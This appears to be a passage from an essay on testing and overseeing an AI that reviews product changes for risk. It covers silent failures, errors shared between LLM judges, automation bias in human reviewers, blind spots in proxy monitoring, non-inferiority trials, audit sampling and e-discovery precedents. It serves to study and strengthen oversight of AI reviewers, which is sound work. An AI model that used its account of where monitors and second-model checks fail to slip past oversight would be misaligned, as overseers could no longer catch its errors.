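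Human reviewers struggle with unfamiliar cases too. A reviewer who has spent years on phone apps may not know what smart glasses can record, and she also has to learn new laws. People coped better than AI when Eiras and colleagues changed the style of chatbot outputs, but recognising the same harmful content in a story is much easier than foreseeing what a new product will do. None of these studies compared AI with professional reviewers on new products. Good reviewers would probably adapt better, because they can ask questions and look things up, but an AI with search tools can do some of that too.

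### Why new products are the hardest case

An email provider can tolerate a spam filter that does badly on unusual messages, because most spam resembles earlier spam. Companies, by contrast, review products largely because some are new. The FTC's order treats completely new products as a material risk for this reason, and past decisions contain the least information about them.

Suppose that 10 of last year's 100 serious risks involved new kinds of product. If an AI catches 90% of the familiar risks and 40% of the new ones, its overall sensitivity is 85%. If half of next year's serious risks involve new kinds of product, its sensitivity will fall to 65%, even though its detection rate for each kind of risk hasn't changed.

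The company could report the result for new products separately, but it would have only 10 cases. A model that catches 4 of the 10 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and adding cases from familiar products won't narrow that range. Results on last year's new products may also be a poor guide to results on next year's, since a model that recognises the dangers of smart glasses may still miss those of a talking toy.

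Meta's answer is to have people handle novel issues. This is sensible when the novelty is obvious, as it would be with the company's first pair of glasses. Run Together would be harder to classify as novel or routine. The app already has maps, first names and activity times, and reviewers have approved each of them. Only the combination lets a stranger find out when a particular woman runs alone. An AI that compares the proposal with past cases could therefore find a close match for every part and treat the whole as routine.

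## Why failures go unnoticed

The sixth premise is that someone would notice if the AI's performance declined. Some failures are obvious. If a faulty update made the AI reviewer block every proposal, product teams would complain within hours. A silent failure is a loss of accuracy that doesn't affect anything the operator routinely checks. For example, if the AI wrongly approves Run Together, the team launches on schedule and the weekly report looks the same as the previous week's.

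### A failure that leaves the totals unchanged

The AI in the earlier cost example has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 70 of the 100 high-risk cases each year and 297 harmless ones, for a total of 367 out of 10,000 cases.

The number of high-risk cases could rise in two ways the following year. The company might build more products of a kind it already knows to be dangerous, raising the number of familiar high-risk cases to 500. Or 100 high-risk cases of an unfamiliar kind might replace harmless ones. If the AI treats the unfamiliar cases as ordinary, it flags only 3% of them.

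| | First year | 500 familiar risks | 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 367 | 635 | 367 |
| Flagged cases that are high-risk | 70 | 350 | 73 |
| Missed risks | 30 | 150 | 127 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 36.5% |

The rise in familiar risks leads to more missed risks, but it also produces 73% more flags, which gives the operator a reason to investigate. When unfamiliar risks rise instead, missed risks increase from 30 to 127 while the number of flags stays at 367. Reviewers who checked every flag wouldn't notice the increase either, because they would find 73 real risks instead of 70.

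The total numbers of flags match exactly only because the AI flags unfamiliar cases as often as harmless ones. An approximate match would hide the problem just as well, since the number of flags varies from year to year.

### Nobody appeals a wrongful approval

If the AI blocks a harmless feature, the team that built it will argue, because they know about the decision and it hurts them. A team has no reason to complain when the AI approves its dangerous feature. The people at risk might complain, but they usually don't know that anyone made a decision.

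A company that relies on complaints will therefore tend to make its AI too lenient. In the earlier example of an AI with three thresholds, raising the threshold from medium to high cut false alarms from 594 to 297 but increased missed risks from 20 to 30. The company would receive about half as many complaints and might conclude that the AI had improved.

YouTube's experience in 2020 shows how much appeals can reveal. The pandemic had sent many of its reviewers home, so it let automated systems remove more videos without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company knowingly accepted more wrongful removals, especially in areas such as child safety. The removals below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), and the appeals and reinstatements from The Independent's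 *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*, both relaying YouTube's reports:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals and removals both nearly doubled, so the share of removals that people appealed rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%. The share of appeals that succeeded was a much better warning, because it doubled.

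Even so, these figures don't show how many removals were wrong, because creators left about 11.1 million removals unchallenged. If all of those were correct, 1.4% of removals were wrong, but if half of them were wrong, the figure would be about 50%. YouTube had also decided not to penalise creators for most videos it removed without human review, which was fair to them but probably gave them less reason to appeal.

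Appeals provide no information about harmful videos that stay up. To estimate how often people see those, YouTube has reviewers check a sample of what people watch. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reports that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in late 2020 were of videos that broke its rules. According to BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time*, the rate had been steady for six quarters. Those quarters include the months of heavier automation, which is some evidence that automation didn't let more harmful videos through, although YouTube had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. The rate also depends on YouTube's own rulings, and NZ Herald noted that nobody had independently audited it.

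The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a more recent case in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had published two posts showing a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta reviewed neither post until the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a different post that insulted her. It identified the two threats only after a second escalation, and then permanently disabled the account.

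The Oversight Board agreed with the ban but was seriously concerned about the delay, and noted that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. It didn't blame automation for the delay, so the case isn't evidence that an AI misjudged the posts. The journalist at least knew about the threats and whom to ask, but a runner whose stalker found her through Run Together might never suspect the feature or the review that approved it.

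The Board also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who had lost their accounts. Many thought that Meta had decided their cases automatically, even on appeal, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these claims anecdotal, and they can't show how often Meta bans people wrongly, because people who feel wronged are much more likely to write. People who had reported a threat and seen nothing happen had less reason to comment on a case about account bans.

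The Board concluded that an appeal isn't effective if the same automated process decides the case again. A company that handled appeals this way would also lose one of the few ways it learns about its AI reviewer's errors. If the AI rejects every appeal against its false alarms, the appeal records will show no false alarms.

### Confident errors and missing labels

An AI that mistakes Run Together for a routine update may be as confident about it as about a real routine update. If the company relies on low confidence to send unfamiliar cases to a reviewer, this one may not be sent.

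Low confidence is still a useful warning. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two classifiers that grade material such as essays and chatbot replies by returning a probability for each permitted answer. On six of the seven datasets with graded ratings, each classifier's less confident verdicts were more likely to be wrong. A company could therefore find many errors by checking those verdicts, but it would miss the errors made with high confidence.

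The usual way to find confident errors is to have people judge the same cases. Before the pandemic, YouTube's reviewers checked videos that its systems had flagged and found millions of harmless ones each quarter. YouTube said it needed human review both to train its systems and to check them.

Once a company lets the AI clear cases without review, its reviewers see only the flagged ones. In the example above, they label 367 cases a year and none of the other 9,633. The company can still calculate what share of the flags were right, but it can't calculate sensitivity. If it retrains the AI on the new labels, the AI will mostly learn more about risks it already catches.

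Meta's audits of automated decisions could supply the missing labels, provided the auditors assess the risks themselves rather than just checking that the AI applied its rules.

### A second model with the same blind spots

A cheaper option is to have another AI check the first one's verdicts, but language models often make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong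 answers that they would have given too.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two chatbot replies in 400 pairs. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then when one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is

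p + ρ × (1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%

So a second judge would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors. If their errors were independent, it would catch 92%.

The models did worse on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, with an average accuracy of 71% and a correlation of 0.60 between their errors. By the same formula, a second judge would catch about 28% of the first one's errors. A majority vote of all three was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average accuracy. Hossain and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.60 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

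Confident errors may be especially hard for another model to catch. Rao and Callison-Burch had LLM judges grade the cases on which the two classifiers were wrong and most confident. The judges repeated the error in 96% of their verdicts for one classifier and 86.5% for the other. If the errors had been independent, the rates would have been about 50% and 48%.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, in which case the models were right to agree. When Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels for a separate group of ten judges (five open models, each with two prompts), the correlation barely changed. But random changes are a weak test, because people may consistently misjudge certain kinds of cases.

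Choosing models from different companies doesn't seem to help much, since the leading ones shared errors about as often across companies as within one. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, and adding weaker models helped more on the safety pairs. There, a vote of six leading and five small models was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the three leading models. On the other pairs, the mixed group did slightly worse than the three, 91.5% against 93.3%, because weaker models also add errors.

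### People who defer to the AI

Companies often have a person approve the AI's verdicts, but this catches errors only if that person sometimes disagrees with the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can lead people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system didn't flag. The second is the greater danger with an AI reviewer, because an approval gives the person nothing specific to check.

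In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video ads with an AI judge's findings on screen, such as garbled text on a product. They accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products, while people who labelled ads without seeing the findings confirmed only 46%.

In 58% of 280 scenes, a majority of the reviewers who saw the judge's findings marked the product as wrong. Reviewers who couldn't see the findings marked it as wrong 26% of the time on average. Some of the extra marks may have been right, because the judge could have pointed out real defects that people had overlooked. That round of reviews had no independent labels, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from undue trust in the judge.

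Experiments in medicine avoid this problem by using cases with known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

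Language models can also mislead doctors, even those trained to use them. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% did so. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, advice containing deliberate errors, and those physicians scored significantly lower.

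A later trial tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other models rated its advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

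That gain is useful but may be smaller in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so the three other models had no particular tendency to share them. If ChatGPT had made the errors itself, the other models might have made them too and shown a green light.

Some reviewers defer less. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt.

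*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, so professional risk reviewers might defer less than these experiments suggest. But 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, compared with only about 1 in 321 of the AI's approvals in the first year of the example above. At that rate, a reviewer could agree with the AI for weeks before she had any reason to doubt it.

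The choice of reviewer may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected data that an AI had labelled. Those with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate because they corrected more of the AI's errors, although they also changed more labels that were right.

A company can also have a reviewer list the dangers of Run Together before she sees the AI's verdict. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation first. But a reviewer who listed the dangers first would be doing most of the review herself, so the company would save little of her time.

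### Monitoring without new labels

Software can also watch for signs of trouble without anyone labelling new cases. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, calls these proxy signals, because they suggest a failure without measuring accuracy. Four common ones are the share of cases flagged, changes in the inputs, the AI's confidence, and disagreement between models. How well they work depends on the failure:

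| | More risks of a familiar kind | First smart glasses | Familiar parts in a dangerous combination | New law, same proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | Changes | May not change | May not change | Doesn't change |
| Inputs | May change | Change | May not change | Don't change |
| AI's confidence | May not change | Falls if the AI recognises that they are new | Falls only if the AI sees a problem | Doesn't change |
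| Disagreement between models | May not change | Rises if their verdicts differ | Rises if only one sees the danger | Rises only if one applies the new law |

The share of cases flagged is a poor measure of sensitivity when serious risks are rare. If the AI's sensitivity fell from 70% to 40% and the cases stayed the same, it would flag 337 a year instead of 367. That is a drop from 7 a week to about 6.5, and chance alone typically moves the weekly number up or down by two or three. A company would be more likely to notice a broken update that made the AI flag everything or nothing.

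Tests for changed inputs compare new proposals with old ones, for example by their length or vocabulary. They would probably detect the first proposals for smart glasses, but they would also raise an alarm if teams started writing proposals with a chatbot, even if the AI handled those equally well. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that simple tests of this kind don't take the model's performance into account. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that the detected shifts may not affect performance. If most alarms turn out to be harmless, staff will probably start to ignore them.

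Averages can also hide a failure that affects only a few cases. The 100 unfamiliar risks in the example are 1% of all cases, so even a large drop in the AI's confidence on them would barely change the average. The survey of proxy signals recommends monitoring subgroups separately. For the running app, this could mean separately tracking proposals that involve school accounts, but someone has to think of that subgroup first.

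More sophisticated methods try to estimate accuracy itself. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) present a method for gradual changes, which they say often cause large but unnoticed losses of accuracy. The method also estimates the uncertainty of its result, and collects a limited number of new labels to make the estimate reliable again. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method based on disagreement that is meant to ignore harmless changes. It worked on several image and healthcare datasets, but its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions.

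Models that share a blind spot will agree with each other, so low disagreement doesn't prove safety either. The correlation between their errors can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority's verdicts became less reliable.

A change in the law is the hardest problem for all four signals to detect. The proposals look the same as before, and if nobody updates the AI's instructions, it approves as many of them with the same confidence. A second model with the same outdated instructions agrees. The company would discover the mistake only if someone who knew about the change looked at a feature the AI had approved.

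## How to test an AI reviewer

Results from other tasks and companies poorly predict how an AI reviewer will perform, so a company has to test it on its own cases. Suppose the company behind the running app has built an AI that reads each proposed product change and clears it for launch or flags it for a reviewer. The company handles 10,000 changes a year, of which about 100 are high-risk.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

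Before anyone sees a result, the company should write down what the AI would take over. In this example, the AI would clear changes without a reviewer but could never block them, and people would still review anything aimed at children. The company should also set the largest rise in missed risks it would accept, say 5 more for every 100 high-risk changes. The right limit depends on how much worse a missed risk is than a false alarm. If the company set the limit after learning that the AI had missed 9 more, a manager who had already promised savings could easily set it at 10.

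Medical researchers set a limit of this kind in a non-inferiority test, which they use when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the usual one. An ordinary test looks for a difference between two treatments, and a small trial often finds no significant difference simply because it is small. In a non-inferiority test, researchers calculate the range in which the true difference probably lies, and the new drug passes only if the worst end of that range is within the limit. If a company tests its AI this way, the AI can't pass just because the company tested too few cases.

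Each new version of the AI should have to match the human reviewers rather than the previous version. If each version's sensitivity only has to come within 5 points of the last one's, three updates could lower sensitivity by 15 points without any of them failing the test.

### Running the AI alongside the reviewers

For a year, the AI and the reviewers judge the same changes, and neither sees the other's verdict. The company doesn't alter the model, the prompt or the threshold during that time. The AI gets each proposal as the product team submitted it, without any questions a reviewer has added, since these could reveal what the reviewer suspects. The AI's verdicts don't affect what launches.

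A panel of experienced reviewers then sets the reference standard. It checks every change that either the AI or the reviewer flagged, and a random fifth of the changes that both cleared. The panel gets these in random order without the earlier verdicts. The results might look like this:

| | Changes | Checked by the panel | High-risk changes found | Estimated high-risk changes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
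| Both flag | 300 | 300 | 63 | 63 |
| Only the reviewer flags | 500 | 500 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the AI flags | 700 | 700 | 10 | 10 |
| Both clear | 8,500 | 1,700 | 3 | 15 |

Each high-risk change found in the last group counts as five, because the panel checked only a fifth of that group. The reviewers therefore caught 75 of an estimated 100 high-risk changes, and the AI caught 73.

Suppose the panel had checked only the 1,200 disagreements, and the company had assumed that every shared verdict was right. It would have counted all 300 shared flags as high-risk and all 8,500 shared clearances as harmless, so the AI would have seemed to catch 310 of 322 high-risk changes (96%) instead of 73 of 100. The disagreements alone do show that the AI missed two more high-risk changes than the reviewers, because a change that both missed adds one to each count of misses. But they don't show what share of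 the high-risk changes either one caught.

A blinded panel may also overlook a danger that only the AI noticed. So after recording its first verdict, the panel should read the AI's and the reviewer's reasons, rewritten in the same format to hide whose they are, and then record a second verdict. If it finds more than one verdict defensible, it should record them all. If it finds a serious danger in a change the reviewer cleared, the company should act immediately rather than wait for the trial to end.

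### How many serious risks the test needs

If the AI catches 80 of 100 high-risk changes, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 percentage points, so its true sensitivity is probably between 72% and 88%. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample needs about 10,000 changes to contain 100 high-risk ones, and few companies could have a panel read them all. The panel in the example therefore checks all the flagged changes, where high-risk ones are common, and only a share of the rest.

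That saves work but adds uncertainty. If 3 high-risk changes are found among 1,700, the whole group of 8,500 could plausibly contain about 3 to 44. The AI's sensitivity could therefore be about 57% to 83%, even if the panel made no mistakes.

The comparison with reviewers is also uncertain. The AI missed two more risks than they did, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 fewer to 11 more. The difference isn't statistically significant, yet the AI fails the non-inferiority test because the company can't rule out that it misses more than 5 extra risks in 100. The number of high-risk cases needed is roughly

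7.85 × d / m²

where d is the share of high-risk cases that only one of the two catches (0.22 here) and m is the accepted rise in missed risks. With that many cases, an AI exactly as good as the reviewers has an 80% chance of passing. For a limit of 5 points, the company needs about 690 high-risk cases, which would take almost seven years to collect. For a limit of 10 points, it needs about 170.

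Most companies will therefore be unable to prove from ordinary cases alone that their AI is nearly as good as their reviewers. They can accept a looser limit or deliberately add high-risk cases.

### Past incidents and invented proposals

The company's own past incidents are a good source of high-risk cases, because the danger turned out to be real. But someone has to restore each file to what it contained on the day of the review, because a later comment such as "see the stalking complaint" would reveal the answer. The company should also mix in harmless changes from the same months, so that the AI can't pick out the high-risk cases by their old document format.

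If newspapers covered an incident, the coverage may be in a language model's training data, and the model may recall the danger instead of working it out. This is called contamination, and it would make the AI look better at foreseeing harm than it is. Removing the company's name may not help if the feature itself is recognisable. Incidents that never became public are safer to test on, as are those that happened after the model's training data ends. If the AI does much better on famous incidents than on these, it is probably recalling the famous ones.

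Past incidents can't cover dangers that haven't happened yet, so people outside the team that built the AI should also write new proposals. Run Together would be a good one, provided the text doesn't mention stalking. It should be paired with a harmless version, such as one that shows popular routes without names or times. An AI that flags both is reacting to the topic rather than the danger.

The human reviewers have to judge these cases too, without knowing which ones are invented. Since a good reviewer may call the product team, someone has to play that team and answer questions from both the reviewer and the AI. This would also test whether the AI asks the right questions, which the studies of written descriptions could not test.

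The company should report results on cases written for the test separately from the rest. The people who write these cases decide how hard they are, so an AI that catches 60% of them won't necessarily catch 60% of real risks. Comparing the AI with human reviewers on the same cases is more informative.

### Later months and unfamiliar products

The company needs to test the AI on past changes that it didn't use to adjust the AI's prompt and threshold. It could adjust the AI on changes from January to June and test it on changes from July to December. This is better than setting aside a random half, because one redesign might produce 40 nearly identical proposals, and a random split could put some of them in each half. The company should also leave one type of product, such as smart glasses, out of the first period to see how the AI handles something it was never adjusted for.

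This leaves fewer cases for the test. With 50 high-risk changes instead of 100, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% grows from 8 to 11 percentage points. Each set of held-out cases also gives a reliable result only once. If engineers rewrite the prompt because the AI misjudged a smart glasses proposal, a better score on the same proposals is little evidence that it will do better on new ones.

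### Combining a few human labels with many AI verdicts

AI verdicts cost less than panel time, so a company may want to use them in place of missing labels. Using these verdicts without correction would carry the AI's errors into the result. LLM judges also tend to avoid extreme ratings (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026).

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to use an AI's verdicts without assuming they are right. To estimate how common something is, the method takes the AI's average verdict on many unlabelled cases and subtracts its average error on a small labelled sample.

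Suppose the company wants to know what share of its changes need a new privacy notice. The AI flags 24% of 10,000 unlabelled changes. The panel labels another 500, chosen at random, and decides that 110 of them (22%) need a notice, while the AI flags 130 (26%). The AI's figure is 4 percentage points too high on these 500, so the corrected estimate for all changes is 24 − 4 = 20%. This is lower than the panel's 22% because the 500 happened to include more changes that need a notice than usual.

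If the AI and the panel agreed on 100 of the changes they picked, the margin of error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 for the panel's labels alone. Without the AI, the panel would have had to label about 980 changes to get the margin down to 2.6 points.

The method helps much less with rare dangers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the number of human labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in the true answers that the AI's verdicts explain. An R² of 0.5 halves the number. But the AI in the parallel trial flags 1,000 changes to catch 73 high-risk ones, which gives an R² of about 0.04. The company would save only about 4% of the labels needed to estimate how common high-risk changes are.

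The estimate can be valid even if the AI's verdicts are poor. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version that gives those verdicts less weight when they are less informative, so the estimate is essentially never worse than one based on the human labels alone. Poor human labels, however, make the estimate invalid, because the method corrects the AI only towards the panel's verdicts. The labelled cases must also be new to the AI. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used for the estimate. If engineers had used those 500 changes to adjust the prompt, the AI's measured error would be too small.

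### Handing over authority in stages

An AI that passes should still take over gradually. The company might first let it clear changes to wording, then routine changes to existing features, and only after that features that reveal something about one user to another. At every stage, human reviewers should keep checking a random sample of what the AI has cleared.

That sample may need to include thousands of changes. Suppose the AI clears 9,000 changes a year, and reviewers check 300 of them and find no missed risks. The AI could still be missing risks in about 1% of the changes it clears, because at that rate the chance of finding none in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n. But 1% of 9,000 is 90, and the company has only about 100 high-risk changes a year, so the AI could have missed nearly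 all of them. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, or 9 missed risks, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 changes and find no missed risks.

In the parallel trial, the AI missed 27 risks among the 9,000 changes it cleared. An audit of 300 of those changes would have had about a 40% chance of finding none of the missed risks. At the same error rate, auditing 3,000 cleared changes a year would find about 9 missed risks, or 2 to 3 a quarter. The company could decide in advance to return the work to reviewers if an audit finds 6 or more in a quarter. If the AI performs as it did in the trial, that would happen in about 3% of quarters. If the number of missed risks doubled, the rule would have about a 30% chance of stopping the AI in a given quarter and about a 76% chance within a year.

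That is slow, so the company needs other reasons to stop. One missed risk that could have killed someone should be enough, whatever the total. If the model or prompt changes, the AI reviewer should be tested again before it clears anything.

The auditors need testing too, since they may stop looking carefully when few of the changes they check are high-risk. The company can slip known dangerous cases into the audit to see whether the auditors notice. It also has to keep enough human reviewers to take the work back if the stopping rule is triggered.

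### How lawyers check discarded documents

American lawyers already do part of this. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents that fit the other side's requests, which are called responsive documents. Large cases can involve millions of documents, so lawyers and software sort them. Lawyers then often run an elusion test, in which they check a random sample of the discarded documents. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are in fact responsive. When few documents are responsive, this rate can be low even if the sorting missed most of them, just as accuracy can be high.

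The measured recall (sensitivity) also depends on which discarded documents lawyers check. In a common workflow, software chooses documents for people to read, and the documents it never chooses form the discard pile. Sampling only this pile misses every responsive document that a person read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives a hypothetical case where this method puts recall at 76%, while sampling all the documents puts it at 37%.

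A court order in an antitrust case about chicken prices, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, 2018), sets out a test that avoids this problem. An expert checks 500 documents marked responsive, 500 that people rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded, without knowing which are which. The lawyers weight the results by the size of each group, as in the parallel trial above. People have to pass a similar test when they do all the sorting. The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the number isn't decisive because the content of the missed documents also matters. If too many important ones turn up, the review continues and the lawyers may have to repeat the test.

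According to ACEDS, judges in two later cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, rejected plans to sample only the discard pile and required samples like these.

### AI against legal reviewers

Companies that sell or use AI for this work have run some of the closest existing equivalents of a parallel trial. Omrani, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Bar* (2024), tested GPT-4 in a live lawsuit. Their employers were Relativity, which sells document review software, and the consultancy Redgrave Data, and the study was part of developing a commercial product. GPT-4 got the same written instructions that the lawyers had started with. Senior lawyers on the case then labelled 547 documents, chosen from groups based on the two earlier verdicts:

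| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First-level reviewers | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |

GPT-4 missed far fewer responsive documents than the reviewers, but many more of the documents it picked were irrelevant. The senior lawyers could see both earlier verdicts, so GPT-4's output may have influenced their decisions.

An estimate of recall can also depend heavily on a few mistakes that the AI and the reviewers share. The published counts imply that GPT-4 missed about 1,900 responsive documents, including about 1,050 that the reviewers had also rejected. The figure of 1,050 is extrapolated from 3 responsive documents in a sample of 90. With so few, the true number could be anywhere from about 220 to 3,000, and that uncertainty alone would put GPT-4's recall anywhere from 93% to 98%.

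A newer study by the law firm Redgrave LLP, from June 2026, compared Relativity's AI tool with a team of 24 people using older software on about 45,000 documents from a public opioid archive. An expert labelled a random 1,000 of these without seeing the earlier verdicts and found 73 responsive. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that the AI caught 88% of the responsive documents and the team caught 64%. Precision was 29% for the AI and 39% for the team. The AI workflow took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, and the team took 1,123 hours. These hours somewhat overstate the AI's advantage if people then have to read the extra documents it flagged.

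The team reported recall of 100% from its own elusion test, because a sample of the documents the software had discarded contained no responsive ones. The team's errors were among the documents that people had read and rejected.

Keeling, who helped lead the study, published his account on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi, a review vendor, describes itself as a neutral participant in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* is more critical, calling the study serious work but questioning its reference standard. After the blind review, the expert saw the AI's reasons for flagging 151 documents he had rejected, and changed 10 verdicts to responsive. Cameron points out that nobody showed the expert arguments against the documents he had accepted, and no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him.

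*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, used 1,600 documents from a real case. The AI's recall was 89% and its precision was 85%, but its results were mixed when it had to sort documents by issue.

These results are better for AI than most results on risk. The standard in the opioid study required judgement about whether a document suggested a breach of federal rules. But the evidence was in the document and the lawyers had defined what to look for, which is often not true in risk review. Responsive documents were also much more common than serious product risks, at about 7% in the opioid study and 45% in the lawsuit, so testing takes far less work.

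### Who should run the test and what to publish

A separate group should run the test, not the team that built the AI or a manager whose budget depends on the result. This group should choose the samples, keep the held-out cases and decide whether the AI has passed. An outside assessor should be able to recheck the group's work. Meta, for example, already has an independent assessor under the FTC's order.

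In the chicken case, the other side's lawyers got the expert's verdicts, the statistics and copies of the missed documents that weren't privileged. If the two sides couldn't agree that the review was complete, a neutral court-appointed official decided. The people a product might harm have no equivalent right to see the evidence or challenge the review.

Even in court, access to such results is uncertain. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit against LinkedIn in which an AI made the final decisions about documents and people checked samples. In June 2026 the judge refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency, but it is hard to identify one without such figures. Two days later, another ruling in the same district required Uber to hand over a random sample of documents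 that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.

A company could publish most of what matters without revealing unreleased products. Before the test, it should publish what the AI will decide, how large a rise in missed risks it will accept, and the stopping rule. Afterwards, it should publish the number of high-risk cases, the sensitivity and specificity of the AI and the reviewers with their margins of error, and the results for each type of product. It should publish the audit results later. It should keep the invented proposals secret, because future models might otherwise be trained on them.

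### Whether testing cancels the savings

This testing takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a review takes two hours, so 10,000 reviews a year take 20,000 hours. Having two panel members read each of the 3,200 changes in the parallel trial would then take 12,800 hours, not counting discussions or invented proposals.

Once the AI takes over, reviewers see only the 1,000 changes it flags, which saves 18,000 hours a year. Auditing 3,000 of the changes the AI clears takes 6,000 hours, so the net saving is 12,000 hours a year. In a little over a year, the hours saved would equal the hours spent on the trial. Even if the AI never takes over, the trial is useful because the panel finds 13 serious risks that the reviewers had cleared.

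A company with 1,000 changes a year would have only about 10 high-risk changes to test on, and auditing 3,000 cleared changes would take more than three years even if reviewers checked every one. It could pool cases with similar companies, or use the AI only as a second reader alongside its reviewers. If it can't afford to measure how many serious risks the AI misses, part of what it saves by replacing its reviewers comes from skipping that measurement.
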